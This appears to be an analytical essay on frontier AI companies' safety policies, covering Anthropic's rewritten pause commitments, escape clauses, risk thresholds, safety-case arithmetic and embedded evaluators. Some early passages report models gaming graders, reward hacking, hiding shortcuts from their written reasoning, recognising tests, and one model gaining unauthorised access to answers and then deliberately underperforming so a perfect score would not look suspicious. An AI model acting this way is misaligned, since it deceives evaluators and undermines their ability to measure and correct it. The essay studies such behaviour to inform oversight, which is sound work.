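A percentage close to 0 or 100 has little room to change, so in their other tests the team compared log-odds. The log-odds of a rate p are ln(p / (1 − p)), and the team subtracted the log-odds under one belief from the log-odds under the other. For the broken promises, the difference is about 0.7 early in training and 4.2 late in training. These differences mean that the belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one.

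The team also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, across 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the grader's supposed preferences gained influence as training went on. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership instead, the results changed comparatively little. A separate experiment used a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b model trained in reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to get a high score. The grader's preferences shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. *Why do models task game*, a study of models from several companies, similarly found that beliefs about oversight and the grader affect whether DeepSeek v4 Pro games a task.

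A model that behaves well only because it expects a reward can get the same test scores as a model that shares its developer's aims, and more tests of the same kind will not tell them apart. Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to grow as companies scale up reinforcement learning, because pleasing the grader works in many environments. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make traits like this reward-seeking more common.

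The versions of o3 in the experiment had no safety training, so the results do not show how a finished product behaves, and almost all the tasks were coding. The experiment counts partly against the pessimists, because the team found a way to tell the two kinds of model apart. But the method requires permission to retrain the model, and it works because the researchers already suspected that the model was trying to please its grader. Simpler methods can fail. In one example, GPT-5.5 decided that a conflict between the grader's wishes and the user's was a test, and sided with the user.

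Models' ability to recognise tests could undermine capability evaluations too. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution. It had reasoned that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model that did this on a weapons test could score below a threshold it was able to cross. Google evidently takes the possibility seriously, since its assessment of weapons risks from Gemini 4 Argon has a section on deliberate underperformance.

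### When the written reasoning stops helping

Evaluators can catch some of this by reading a model's reasoning, but developers can accidentally spoil that evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. The run was small and not part of any product, according to the passage of Google's technical report that Cheng quotes.

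During training, features of the model's solutions that are associated with cheating became 26% more common, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought that the model was cheating less. The share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start of training, the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

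Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning. The model in that run still mentioned its shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. This is one small experiment, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger models. Google cites the experiment as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

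A company that knows not to train against a model's reasoning may still do so by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to its training signal in about 8% of training episodes. This was at least the company's second such incident.

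Researchers can also study what happens inside a model, not only the text it produces. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Researchers changed Claude Fable 5's behaviour by acting on its internal representation of the grader. This is an early piece of the understanding that Hubinger hoped for. But his evaluations would have to show that a model contains no problem at all, which is much harder than searching it for a known concept such as grading.

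### Early safety evaluations

Safety evaluations have improved since 2023, when Hubinger knew of no reliable method. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes how Britain's AI Security Institute simulates the inside of an AI company and observes what a model does when it helps with safety work. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in Google tests designed to tempt it to. These results are some evidence of good behaviour, but weaker if the model can recognise a simulation.

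Evaluators often report such results by comparison. In July 2026 Apollo Research assessed GPT-5.6 Sol for scheming, its term for covertly working against developers. Its *Scheming research* reports no evidence of substantially higher catastrophic risk than in the models used for comparison. METR detected more cheating by the same model than by any other public model it had tested in one of its standard setups, according to Højmark and colleagues. The two findings are compatible, because cheating on a coding task is far less serious than a catastrophic plot. But comparing a model with earlier ones does not establish how safe it is in absolute terms. If every new model were slightly riskier than the last, each could pass while the total risk kept rising.

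### The cost of declaring a threshold crossed

Someone at the company has to decide what an unclear result means, and that decision can severely disrupt the company's work. The higher thresholds in Anthropic's old policy included CBRN-4, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and AI R&D-5, for models that could dramatically speed up AI progress. People generally understood that crossing either would require Anthropic to protect its models against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time except by pausing development, potentially for years, or by restricting the company's work so tightly that the effect would be similar to a pause. Anthropic's leadership thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching such capabilities within two years.

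Karnofsky writes that Anthropic knew declaring either line crossed "could be extremely damaging", and he saw little public benefit in doing so. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities and that the safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions. According to Williams and Freund, the company gave this incentive as one of its reasons for the 2026 rewrite.

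Karnofsky had pushed for the new policy for about a year, so he had reason to stress the old one's faults. Still, an insider's admission of pressure is stronger evidence than an outsider's suspicion.

The ASL-3 decision of 2025 is only limited evidence that companies resist such pressure, because Anthropic could add safeguards and continue developing. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* describes a similar case, in which Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos and Fable 5 had crossed its threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons but not the one for novel types. The company added protections for both, and again could continue developing. These decisions show that Anthropic will act on weak evidence when the burden is manageable, but they are much weaker evidence of what it would do if the same findings meant stopping for years.

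That essay proposes intermediate warning levels, so that outsiders can follow a company's decisions between thresholds. These levels might also reduce the pressure, because each step would disrupt the company less than a single jump from normal business to a pause.

Anthropic removed the automatic pause that had penalized it for reporting a high risk. Its Risk Reports now assess the overall level of risk and explain why the company decided to continue. Karnofsky expects honesty to be easier when a report only has to describe the risk and the company has not imposed unreasonable consequences on itself for reaching a particular conclusion. That is plausible, but the change removes the incentive problem by letting Anthropic report a high risk without having promised to stop.

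### Outside evaluators

A company could instead keep the costly duty and let outsiders judge the evidence. In September 2026 leading AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to employees' access to training, testing and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught some recent incidents, which arose much earlier in development.

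In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months inside the company. The team will study whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control, whether models do so in tests or in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within the agreed access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models and will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

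These projects address several of the objections. Outsiders may try methods the company's staff did not think of, and training records give them evidence that a final test cannot. Outsiders also do not bear the cost of a pause, although they depend on the company for access.

OpenAI keeps considerable control over what the public learns. It may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research cannot publish findings based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo Research can establish them independently, though it may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but notes that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's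 chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits could prevent Apollo Research from reaching a definite finding.

Anthropic's policy requires an independent review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model far more capable than the ordinary thresholds demand and Anthropic considers the report significantly redacted. Williams and Freund conclude that, for now, the company will be evaluating its own work. Anthropic says it does not require broader reviews because no well-established organisations exist to carry them out. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create such organisations by committing to work with them.

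Better access will not give evaluators an understanding-based test, because nobody has built one. It also does not determine what companies do with the evaluators' findings. Apollo Research warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on companies' development decisions.

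## How safe is safe enough to continue

Even if reliable tests led evaluators to agree that a model had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, someone would still have to decide whether that risk was high enough for the company to stop. Siméon Campos, of the French nonprofit SaferAI, argued in 2023 that RSPs left this decision out. Other dangerous industries first set a tolerable probability of harm and then show that their systems are below it, whereas RSPs start with a list of dangerous capabilities.

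### Setting a limit on risk

Campos had spent several months studying safety standards in dangerous industries, mainly nuclear power, and was helping to write standards for AI. He described a procedure in which a company first decides how likely and how severe a harm it will accept. It searches systematically for everything that could go wrong, estimates how likely and how severe each danger is, and changes the project until every estimate is within the limit. It then keeps checking whether the estimates still hold and reports them to the people exposed. Campos thought capability evaluations were useful for monitoring dangers already identified, but they do not establish how much danger is acceptable.

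One of Campos's examples was a bioweapons threshold that ARC Evals had presented. A model would cross it if its step-by-step help made most people with any life-sciences degree about as effective at developing a bioweapon as people with specialised PhDs working without AI. Campos asked why the threshold required most graduates to reach that level, and whether it would be fine if only 10% of them could.

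Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10 million people have such a degree and one in a million of them would try to build a weapon in a given year. A model that made 60% of graduates capable would add six capable attackers a year. A model that made 10% capable would add one, and would be below the threshold. The threshold doesn't settle whether one is acceptable. To decide that, a company would need to estimate the attacker's chance of success and the likely number of deaths, and compare them with a limit. Campos's example of a limit was a 0.1% chance of killing more than 1% of humanity.

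Campos found the same gap in Anthropic's first policy, which called an ASL-3 model "unlikely" to be able to persist in the real world. It matters a great deal whether "unlikely" means one in ten or one in a thousand, and he doubted that Anthropic's staff could demonstrate the lower figure. If an event that a company called unlikely happens, nobody can tell whether the company misjudged the risk or had bad luck.

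Campos compared ARC Evals' outline of an RSP with ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general guidelines for managing risk.

| ARC Evals' outline | Matching step in ISO 31000 | What Campos thought the outline lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Limits: which capabilities would make it unsafe to continue | Decide how much risk of each type to accept, and how to measure likelihood and harm | A stated likelihood, and a reason to think that models that pass the tests are safe |
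| Protections and evaluation: which safeguards are necessary, and how to catch early warning signs | Analyse the sources, likelihood and consequences of risk, and compare them with the limit | A systematic search for risks, including those from several capabilities combined |
| Response: whether the developer is ready to pause | Choose a treatment, which can mean not starting the activity | A way to show that the safeguards bring the risk below the limit |
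| Accountability: whether outsiders can check | Monitor, review and report | Reports to the people exposed before they bear most of the risk |

The missing limit makes it hard to judge the safeguards. Anthropic designed ASL-3 security to make theft by a state expensive, which leaves a real chance that a state succeeds. Campos wanted to know what would happen after such a theft. Without an estimate of the consequences and a limit to compare it with, nobody can say whether the security is good enough.

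Campos acknowledged that most people involved in European standard-setting considered ISO 31000 weak. It lets an organisation choose its own risk limit, so a company could follow it while accepting a 5% annual chance of catastrophe. But if the company published that figure, outsiders could object to it and would notice if the company later raised it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) continues the comparison between company frameworks and international standards, and examines how each could be used to improve the other.

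One defender of RSPs agreed that the existing policies were insufficient, but said the real disagreement was over whether adopting them would make better regulation easier.

### Nuclear reactors and ASL-3

Campos cited the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as an example of a numerical limit. The commission requires reactor designs to have a theoretical core damage risk of no more than 1 in 10,000 a year. American utilities ask for 1 in 100,000, and the best operating plants achieve about 1 in a million.

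Campos also asked forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew for their estimates of the chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction in a year. Several were above 1%, and the highest was 5%, 500 times the reactor limit.

The survey was very informal. Campos did not report how many people he asked, how he chose them or how they reached their answers, and people he knew may have been more worried than most experts. The estimates also assumed that developers would be no better at measuring capabilities than they were in 2023. A reactor core can be damaged without anyone dying, so if the AI estimates were right, the comparison would understate how much worse the AI risk is. But engineers can calculate a reactor's risk from the known ways its parts fail, and nobody has comparable knowledge of AI models.

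Campos answered this kind of doubt by pointing to nuclear power, where engineers in the 1970s had to estimate the risk of rare accidents that they understood poorly, and improved with practice. He proposed a better survey for AI, in which an independent body would choose a representative group of forecasters, risk managers and AI experts. They would estimate the annual chance that particular states would steal an ASL-3 system, and the chance that a thief would then leak it or use it for biological or cyber attacks. They would also estimate the chance of a catastrophic accident before the ASL-4 tests triggered, and publish their methods.

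Humanity has survived the year and a half since Anthropic began using ASL-3 protections in May 2025. This is weak evidence about the risk estimates, because the chance of surviving that long would be about 92% even if the annual risk were 5%, and about 98% if it were 1%. Anthropic also turned the protections on as a precaution, so the first model that had them may not have been dangerous enough to count as a test.

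Less extreme events are more informative. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in virtually every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks, in some cases for less than $50 a run. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension, citing national security. So far, these models have not caused a catastrophe on the scale Anthropic defined in 2023. If experts had made the forecasts of theft, leaks and attacks that Campos asked for, researchers could now start scoring them.

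### The arithmetic of a safety case

A safety case could supply the missing argument if its evidence were strong enough. One AI safety researcher has worked through what such a case would require for an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. The researcher set the limit at a 0.25% chance of existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, over the AI company's lifetime, guessing that typical moral views would accept this much risk without further delay. For comparison, about 0.7% of the world's population dies each year.

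The hardest part is ruling out scheming. Suppose all the company's tests and experiments are reassuring, and experts then put the chance that the model is scheming at 3%. The researcher considered this scenario optimistic and gave it perhaps a 15% chance of happening. For simplicity, assume that a scheming model would certainly cause a catastrophe.

A 3% chance of scheming means odds of 97 to 3 that the model is safe, or about 32 to 1. A 0.25% chance means odds of 399 to 1. New evidence changes the odds according to Bayes' rule:

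new odds of safety = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the model is safe ÷ probability of the evidence if it is scheming)

The company therefore needs evidence with a ratio of 399 ÷ 32.3, or about 12.3, which the researcher gives as 13 to 1. The table shows how strong the evidence must be for other starting points and looser limits.

| Initial chance of scheming | Evidence needed for 0.25% risk | Evidence needed for 1% risk | Evidence needed for 5% risk |
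|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12 to 1 | 3 to 1 | None |
| 20% | 100 to 1 | 25 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| 50% | 399 to 1 | 99 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
| 90% | 3,591 to 1 | 891 to 1 | 171 to 1 |

Passing a test would be 13-to-1 evidence of safety if safe models always passed and scheming models passed only one time in 13. But a scheming model that recognises the test will try to pass. If safe models pass 99% of the time and scheming models 90%, a pass is only 1.1-to-1 evidence of safety. Twenty-seven such passes would together provide about 13-to-1 evidence if the tests were independent, but a model that recognises one test will probably recognise the others.

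A company could instead accept the 3% and try to contain the model by restricting its access and monitoring what it does. To reach 0.25%, these measures would have to stop a scheming model from causing a catastrophe in 11 cases out of 12. The researcher thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that a company couldn't achieve even a tenfold reduction and stay competitive, and about a 25% chance that it couldn't achieve a fourfold one. The company would also have to protect the model's weights from the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The researcher thought companies had less than a 20% chance of making the whole safety case if they built such an AI within four years.

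On optimistic assumptions, the researcher estimated that earlier AI systems would speed up the work enough to add the equivalent of six years of research. Five of those years would come from systems that make research ten times as fast, but the company would first need good evidence that these systems were not sabotaging the research.

The forecasts are one person's judgement, but the arithmetic depends on the starting probability rather than on them. Experts disagree most about that probability. Someone who thinks a model has only a 0.2% chance of scheming needs no further evidence, while someone who starts at 90% needs stronger evidence than any known test could provide. A company could therefore largely determine the result by choosing its own assessors. The researcher suggested relying on the estimates of safety experts whom both companies and governments respect.

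A limit for each company would also allow the total risk to grow with the number of companies. Five companies that each had an independent 0.25% chance of causing a catastrophe would together have a chance of about 1.2%. The researcher thought that ideally the whole industry would share a single permanent risk budget of roughly 0.25%.

### When a strict standard amounts to a halt

Suppose a company promised not to build AI beyond some threshold until it had met the 0.25% limit, and nobody knew how to meet it. The company would have to stop at the threshold and stay there. Hubinger favoured this route to a full stop. Pessimists reply that no company has adopted such a standard.

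Anthropic's old policy came closest, with security requirements that could have meant pausing for years. Once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, the policy also required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case," similar to a safety case, explaining how it had reduced the risk from misaligned goals.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. It acknowledged that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it wanted, so it also published a report on the model's sabotage risk. Two weeks later the rewritten policy dropped the commitment to an affirmative case, as Williams and Freund note. The rewrite had been under discussion for about a year, so Opus 4.6 probably did not cause it. The change still supports the pessimists, because the one company whose rules might have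 led to a halt rewrote them before they could.

Advocates of a halt have not given a number either. Barnett and Scher's "justified confidence" and the 2025 superintelligence statement's "broad scientific consensus" are no more exact than Anthropic's old promise of acceptable risk. But while people argue about what a vague standard requires, development usually continues under an RSP and stays stopped under a halt. A halt could therefore delay AI's benefits long after the risk had become acceptable.

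### Grading the companies' standards

Campos's criticism still applies to the policies that companies have published. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in other industries. The median score was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%, so a typical company could close much of the gap by adopting measures that a competitor has already promised.

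None of the twelve companies defined its risk tolerance by both probability and severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not state what probability of it was acceptable. xAI gave a figure for misuse, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but set no tolerance for losing control of an AI. Google DeepMind explicitly declined to set acceptance criteria for misalignment. No company specified how often its safeguards could fail, for example by promising that fewer than 1% of attempts to get around them would succeed. Among the safeguards, measures to ensure that a model is safe even if it has dangerous capabilities scored worst, with a median of 6%.

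Campos co-wrote this assessment, and its criteria follow a risk-management framework he helped write. The low scores are therefore not independent support for his views. Stelling and colleagues do publish the quotations behind each score, so readers can check the scoring. They also stress that they graded written commitments, which may differ from what companies do.

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on AI, but seven outside experts assigned the grades in its *AI Safety Index*. Reviewers for the 2025 edition found that companies lacked measurable thresholds and clear triggers for safeguards. In the 2026 edition, reviewers again found that thresholds were rarely quantitative.

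| Company | SaferAI's overall score for the framework, 2025 | Future of Life Institute's grade for safety frameworks, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

Both assessments put Anthropic and OpenAI first, but they differ on whether Meta or Google DeepMind ranks higher. The Future of Life Institute gave no company a grade above D+ for its plan to prevent existential catastrophe.

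### Risk compared with rivals

Companies have also changed what they measure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment to "keep risks below acceptable levels". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society. It says that if one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

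Anthropic may now justify continuing partly by arguing that its systems add relatively little to the risks that other companies' systems unavoidably pose, which it calls marginal risk analysis. If this argument plays a major role in a decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, and to explain why the benefits justify it.

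The argument that a company adds little marginal risk by continuing is stronger for some dangers than for others. Suppose five companies sell models that could help the same terrorists, creating a 2% annual chance of an attack. If one company withdraws its model, the terrorists use another, so each company can truthfully report that it adds almost nothing, even though together they create the whole 2%. If instead each company has a separate 2% chance of losing control of its own AI, the chance that at least one does is about 9.6%, and it falls to about 7.8% if one company stops. The argument is therefore much weaker for loss of control, the danger that most worries the pessimists, unless the company's safety research protects the others.

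Other companies have made similar changes. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had added a provision allowing it to consider marginal risk relative to competitors when deciding on a release. Meta's threshold applied only if its model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, and OpenAI also allowed comparisons with rivals. If every company measures itself against the others, one company's lower standard makes it easier for the rest to lower theirs. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has pointed out that a fixed standard could put a careful company at a disadvantage.

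The change also affects when a company can resume after a pause. Under ISO 31000, a company would continue once it had brought the risk within its limit. Anthropic now promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make a strong safety argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. If it is clearly ahead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In that case, a rival's progress could end the delay even if Anthropic's model had become no safer.

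## Whether companies keep the promise to pause

A conditional pause protects people only if the company keeps its word when stopping becomes expensive. Anthropic is the best-documented case, because it published the first such promise and every revision since. It dropped the promise in February 2026, before any model had triggered a pause. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted or cancelled releases of finished models over safety concerns, but both kept developing newer ones.

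### From a commitment to a recommendation

The emergency exception in Anthropic's 2023 policy applied only if someone was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI would help defend against it. A competitor having weaker safeguards would not have been enough.

Williams and Freund explain that in October 2024 Anthropic kept its commitment to pause but widened the exception. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and so posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own systems, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. This clause was in a footnote, and many readers thought the commitment was binding.

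Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the general commitment to pause. The company still promises to delay development in two situations that depend on its rivals.

| Version | In force from | Commitment to pause | Threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Yes, except in an extreme emergency | None |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Yes, unless a rival passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards | One added |
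| 2.1 and 2.2 | March and May 2025 | Unchanged | Two: automating an entry-level researcher's work, and dramatically speeding up AI progress |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Dropped, apart from the two situations that depend on rivals | One: fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Still dropped, but Anthropic states that it remains free to pause | One, met either by replacing all the company's researchers at a competitive cost or by doubling the pace of AI progress |
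| 3.2 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | Still dropped | Still includes doubling the pace of progress |

Version 3.4 was still the current one when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December 2026.

The changes to the research threshold matter because AI's ability to do research is the capability most likely to speed up everything else. Anthropic's working definition of the higher of its two old thresholds was already two years of progress in one. The 2026 rewrite therefore removed the lower threshold, and AI must now be considerably better at research before the policy treats that ability as dangerous.

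Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) clarified that doubling the pace of progress means doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve. Doubling researchers' productivity may not achieve this, because experiments also need computing power. The threshold also requires Anthropic to find it plausible that automated research caused much of the doubling, so simply buying twice as many chips would not meet it.

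Anthropic's record on smaller promises is better. In a review of its first year under the policy, the company reported that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or make several attempts. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, but concluded that it needed to track its compliance better and make its policies more flexible.

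### Escape clauses at three companies

The value of a conditional pause depends heavily on how easily the company can exempt itself. When METR first described RSPs in 2023, it suggested an escape clause that would be embarrassing to use. To invoke it, a company would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe, and make clear that AI systems, including its own, posed an immediate risk of catastrophe.

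OpenAI added its own clause in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind added one in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

| Policy | When the company may relax its safeguards | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | In an extreme emergency where AI would help with defence | Consult governments and make its case publicly as far as possible |
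| Anthropic, 2024 | When a rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, 2025 | When a rival develops or releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm the facts, announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival |
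| Google DeepMind, 2025 | When other developers do not adopt similar protections | No conditions attached |

OpenAI's clause is the most demanding of the three written for ordinary competition, because the company must keep stronger safeguards than the rival it cites. But if the rival has almost no safeguards, this requires very little. Google DeepMind describes its measures as recommendations for the whole industry and warns that whether it adopts them may depend on what others do. Anthropic reached a similar position a year later.

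Anthropic's 2024 clause and its 2026 policy would often lead to the same decision if Anthropic knew how careful its rivals were, because under both, one careless rival is enough to free it from the stricter standard. They differ when Anthropic does not know. Suppose it has four rivals near the threshold, knows that three of them have strong safeguards, and knows nothing about the fourth. Under the 2024 policy, it had to stop until its own safeguards were ready, because it knew of no careless rival. The 2026 policy requires a delay only if there is strong evidence that all four have strong safeguards, so Anthropic may continue.

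Such uncertainty is normal. Karnofsky says it is very hard to know how well competitors protect their models, or what the models they use only internally can do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the four rivals has an 80% chance of being careful, and that Anthropic has a 50% chance of getting strong evidence that a careful rival is careful. If the rivals are independent, all four are careful about 41% of the time, but Anthropic has strong evidence that all four are careful less than 3% of the time. Embedded evaluators and published risk assessments could raise the second figure, which is one reason the quality of outside evaluation matters so much to the new policy.

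Anthropic's other promise, to delay if it is clearly in the lead, is similarly limited because it requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. Karnofsky describes the promises about competitors as a signal of the company's intentions, and thinks their benefits and downsides are both fairly small.

### What Anthropic offers instead

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's own commitments are fairly modest. It will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, including filters on the model's answers and controls on who may bypass them. If a rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost or less, it will make a significant effort to match it, but it does not promise to delay a model to do so.

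The second list contains many of the requirements that used to trigger the pause if unmet, including security strong enough to resist attackers backed by leading states. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It thinks the best way to implement these recommendations would be for third parties to decide which developers need to make a safety argument and whether the argument is good enough.

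Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with target dates. The goals are not binding, but the company publicly grades its own progress and promises to try not to weaken goals simply because it cannot meet them. Karnofsky argues that such targets work better than the old requirements because staff believe they can reach them. In his view, the RSP's clearest success was making models hard to jailbreak for help with weapons. Many teams with other priorities had to cooperate, and he doubts they would have managed it without a shared target. The requirement to resist state-backed hackers seemed out of reach, so it did not motivate anyone in the same way.

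The first results give him some support. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal that the company set in February with only moderate confidence of reaching it. The goal was to develop an internal method of finding jailbreaks that matched the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early. Another goal was to launch research projects on very strong security, which the company had done by April. But launching a project doesn't guarantee that level of security, and the old policy would have made Anthropic wait until it had achieved it.

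The Risk Reports are more substantial. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, devotes more than 60 pages to the danger that its models have harmful goals. The argument rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe hidden misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, for instance if models recognise tests more often than it believes, and includes Claude's review of the assessment. Outsiders can criticise an argument this detailed, which they could not do with a bare statement that a model was below a threshold.

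Later versions of the policy gave more power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. These changes improve oversight, but the policy doesn't let reviewers or the trust make the company stop because the risk is too high. The one exception is that the trust must approve a report that depends heavily on comparisons with rivals.

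### The case for dropping the promise

Anthropic's main reason is that pausing alone would hand the lead to less careful rivals. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone. According to Semafor, the chief executives of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

The premise that rivals would continue is not enough to support this argument, because a pause by the leading company also removes a competitor whose products push the others to move faster, and it might persuade governments that the danger is serious. Karnofsky takes the possible effect on governments seriously, but expects that in the current political climate an early pause would make Anthropic look deluded and help its rivals raise money and recruit. He thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances.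 He has written a private document about what those circumstances might be, but does not trust himself to turn them into a rule.

Pessimists can accept all of this and still object to the timing. Anthropic admitted in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others continued without strong safeguards, had "not yet arisen". It could have kept the promise until that happened. Karnofsky says waiting would not obviously have been wrong, but that the old rules were already distorting the company's priorities and its assessment of risk. He thought the roadmap could not work alongside those rules, because safety teams would not know whether to aim for what was achievable or for whatever would make the risk very low.

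Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, reduce the choice to three options:

1. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and actually paused when it could not meet the safeguards. It would then have fallen behind and, in its own view, lost its ability to do safety research.
2. It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause when the time came. This would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot.
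3. It could drop the commitment, explain why, and add other measures.

Williams and Freund would rather a company be honest about its constraints than make a commitment it would not follow. They first reacted rather negatively to Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, and they still think it makes the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking an explicit promise to pause would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, but a company will attract less attention if it admits in a report that the risk is too high and justifies the release anyway. This worries them less than it might, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

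Their approval is conditional. They fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without copying the Risk Reports. They would have liked Anthropic to promise more of what it can do alone, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for releasing the most capable models. They also argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should push hard for regulation, and that Anthropic seems to be doing less than its own argument implies.

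The three options fairly summarize what a company intent on staying at the frontier could do, but pessimists reject the premise that it should stay there. They think that if even Anthropic could not find an acceptable way to keep the promise, governments should impose a halt on every company at once. Anthropic partly agrees about the need for coordination. In June 2026 it called for AI developers to establish a way to slow down or pause if AI systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). It also repeated its warning that slowing down alone could backfire.

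### What Anthropic had promised

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP tied the company to the mast, as Ulysses was tied so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Habryka had been asking them about an earlier, vague understanding that Anthropic would not push forward the state of the art. He says they told him that the RSP, by contrast, was an explicit commitment. Some also said the company was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers.

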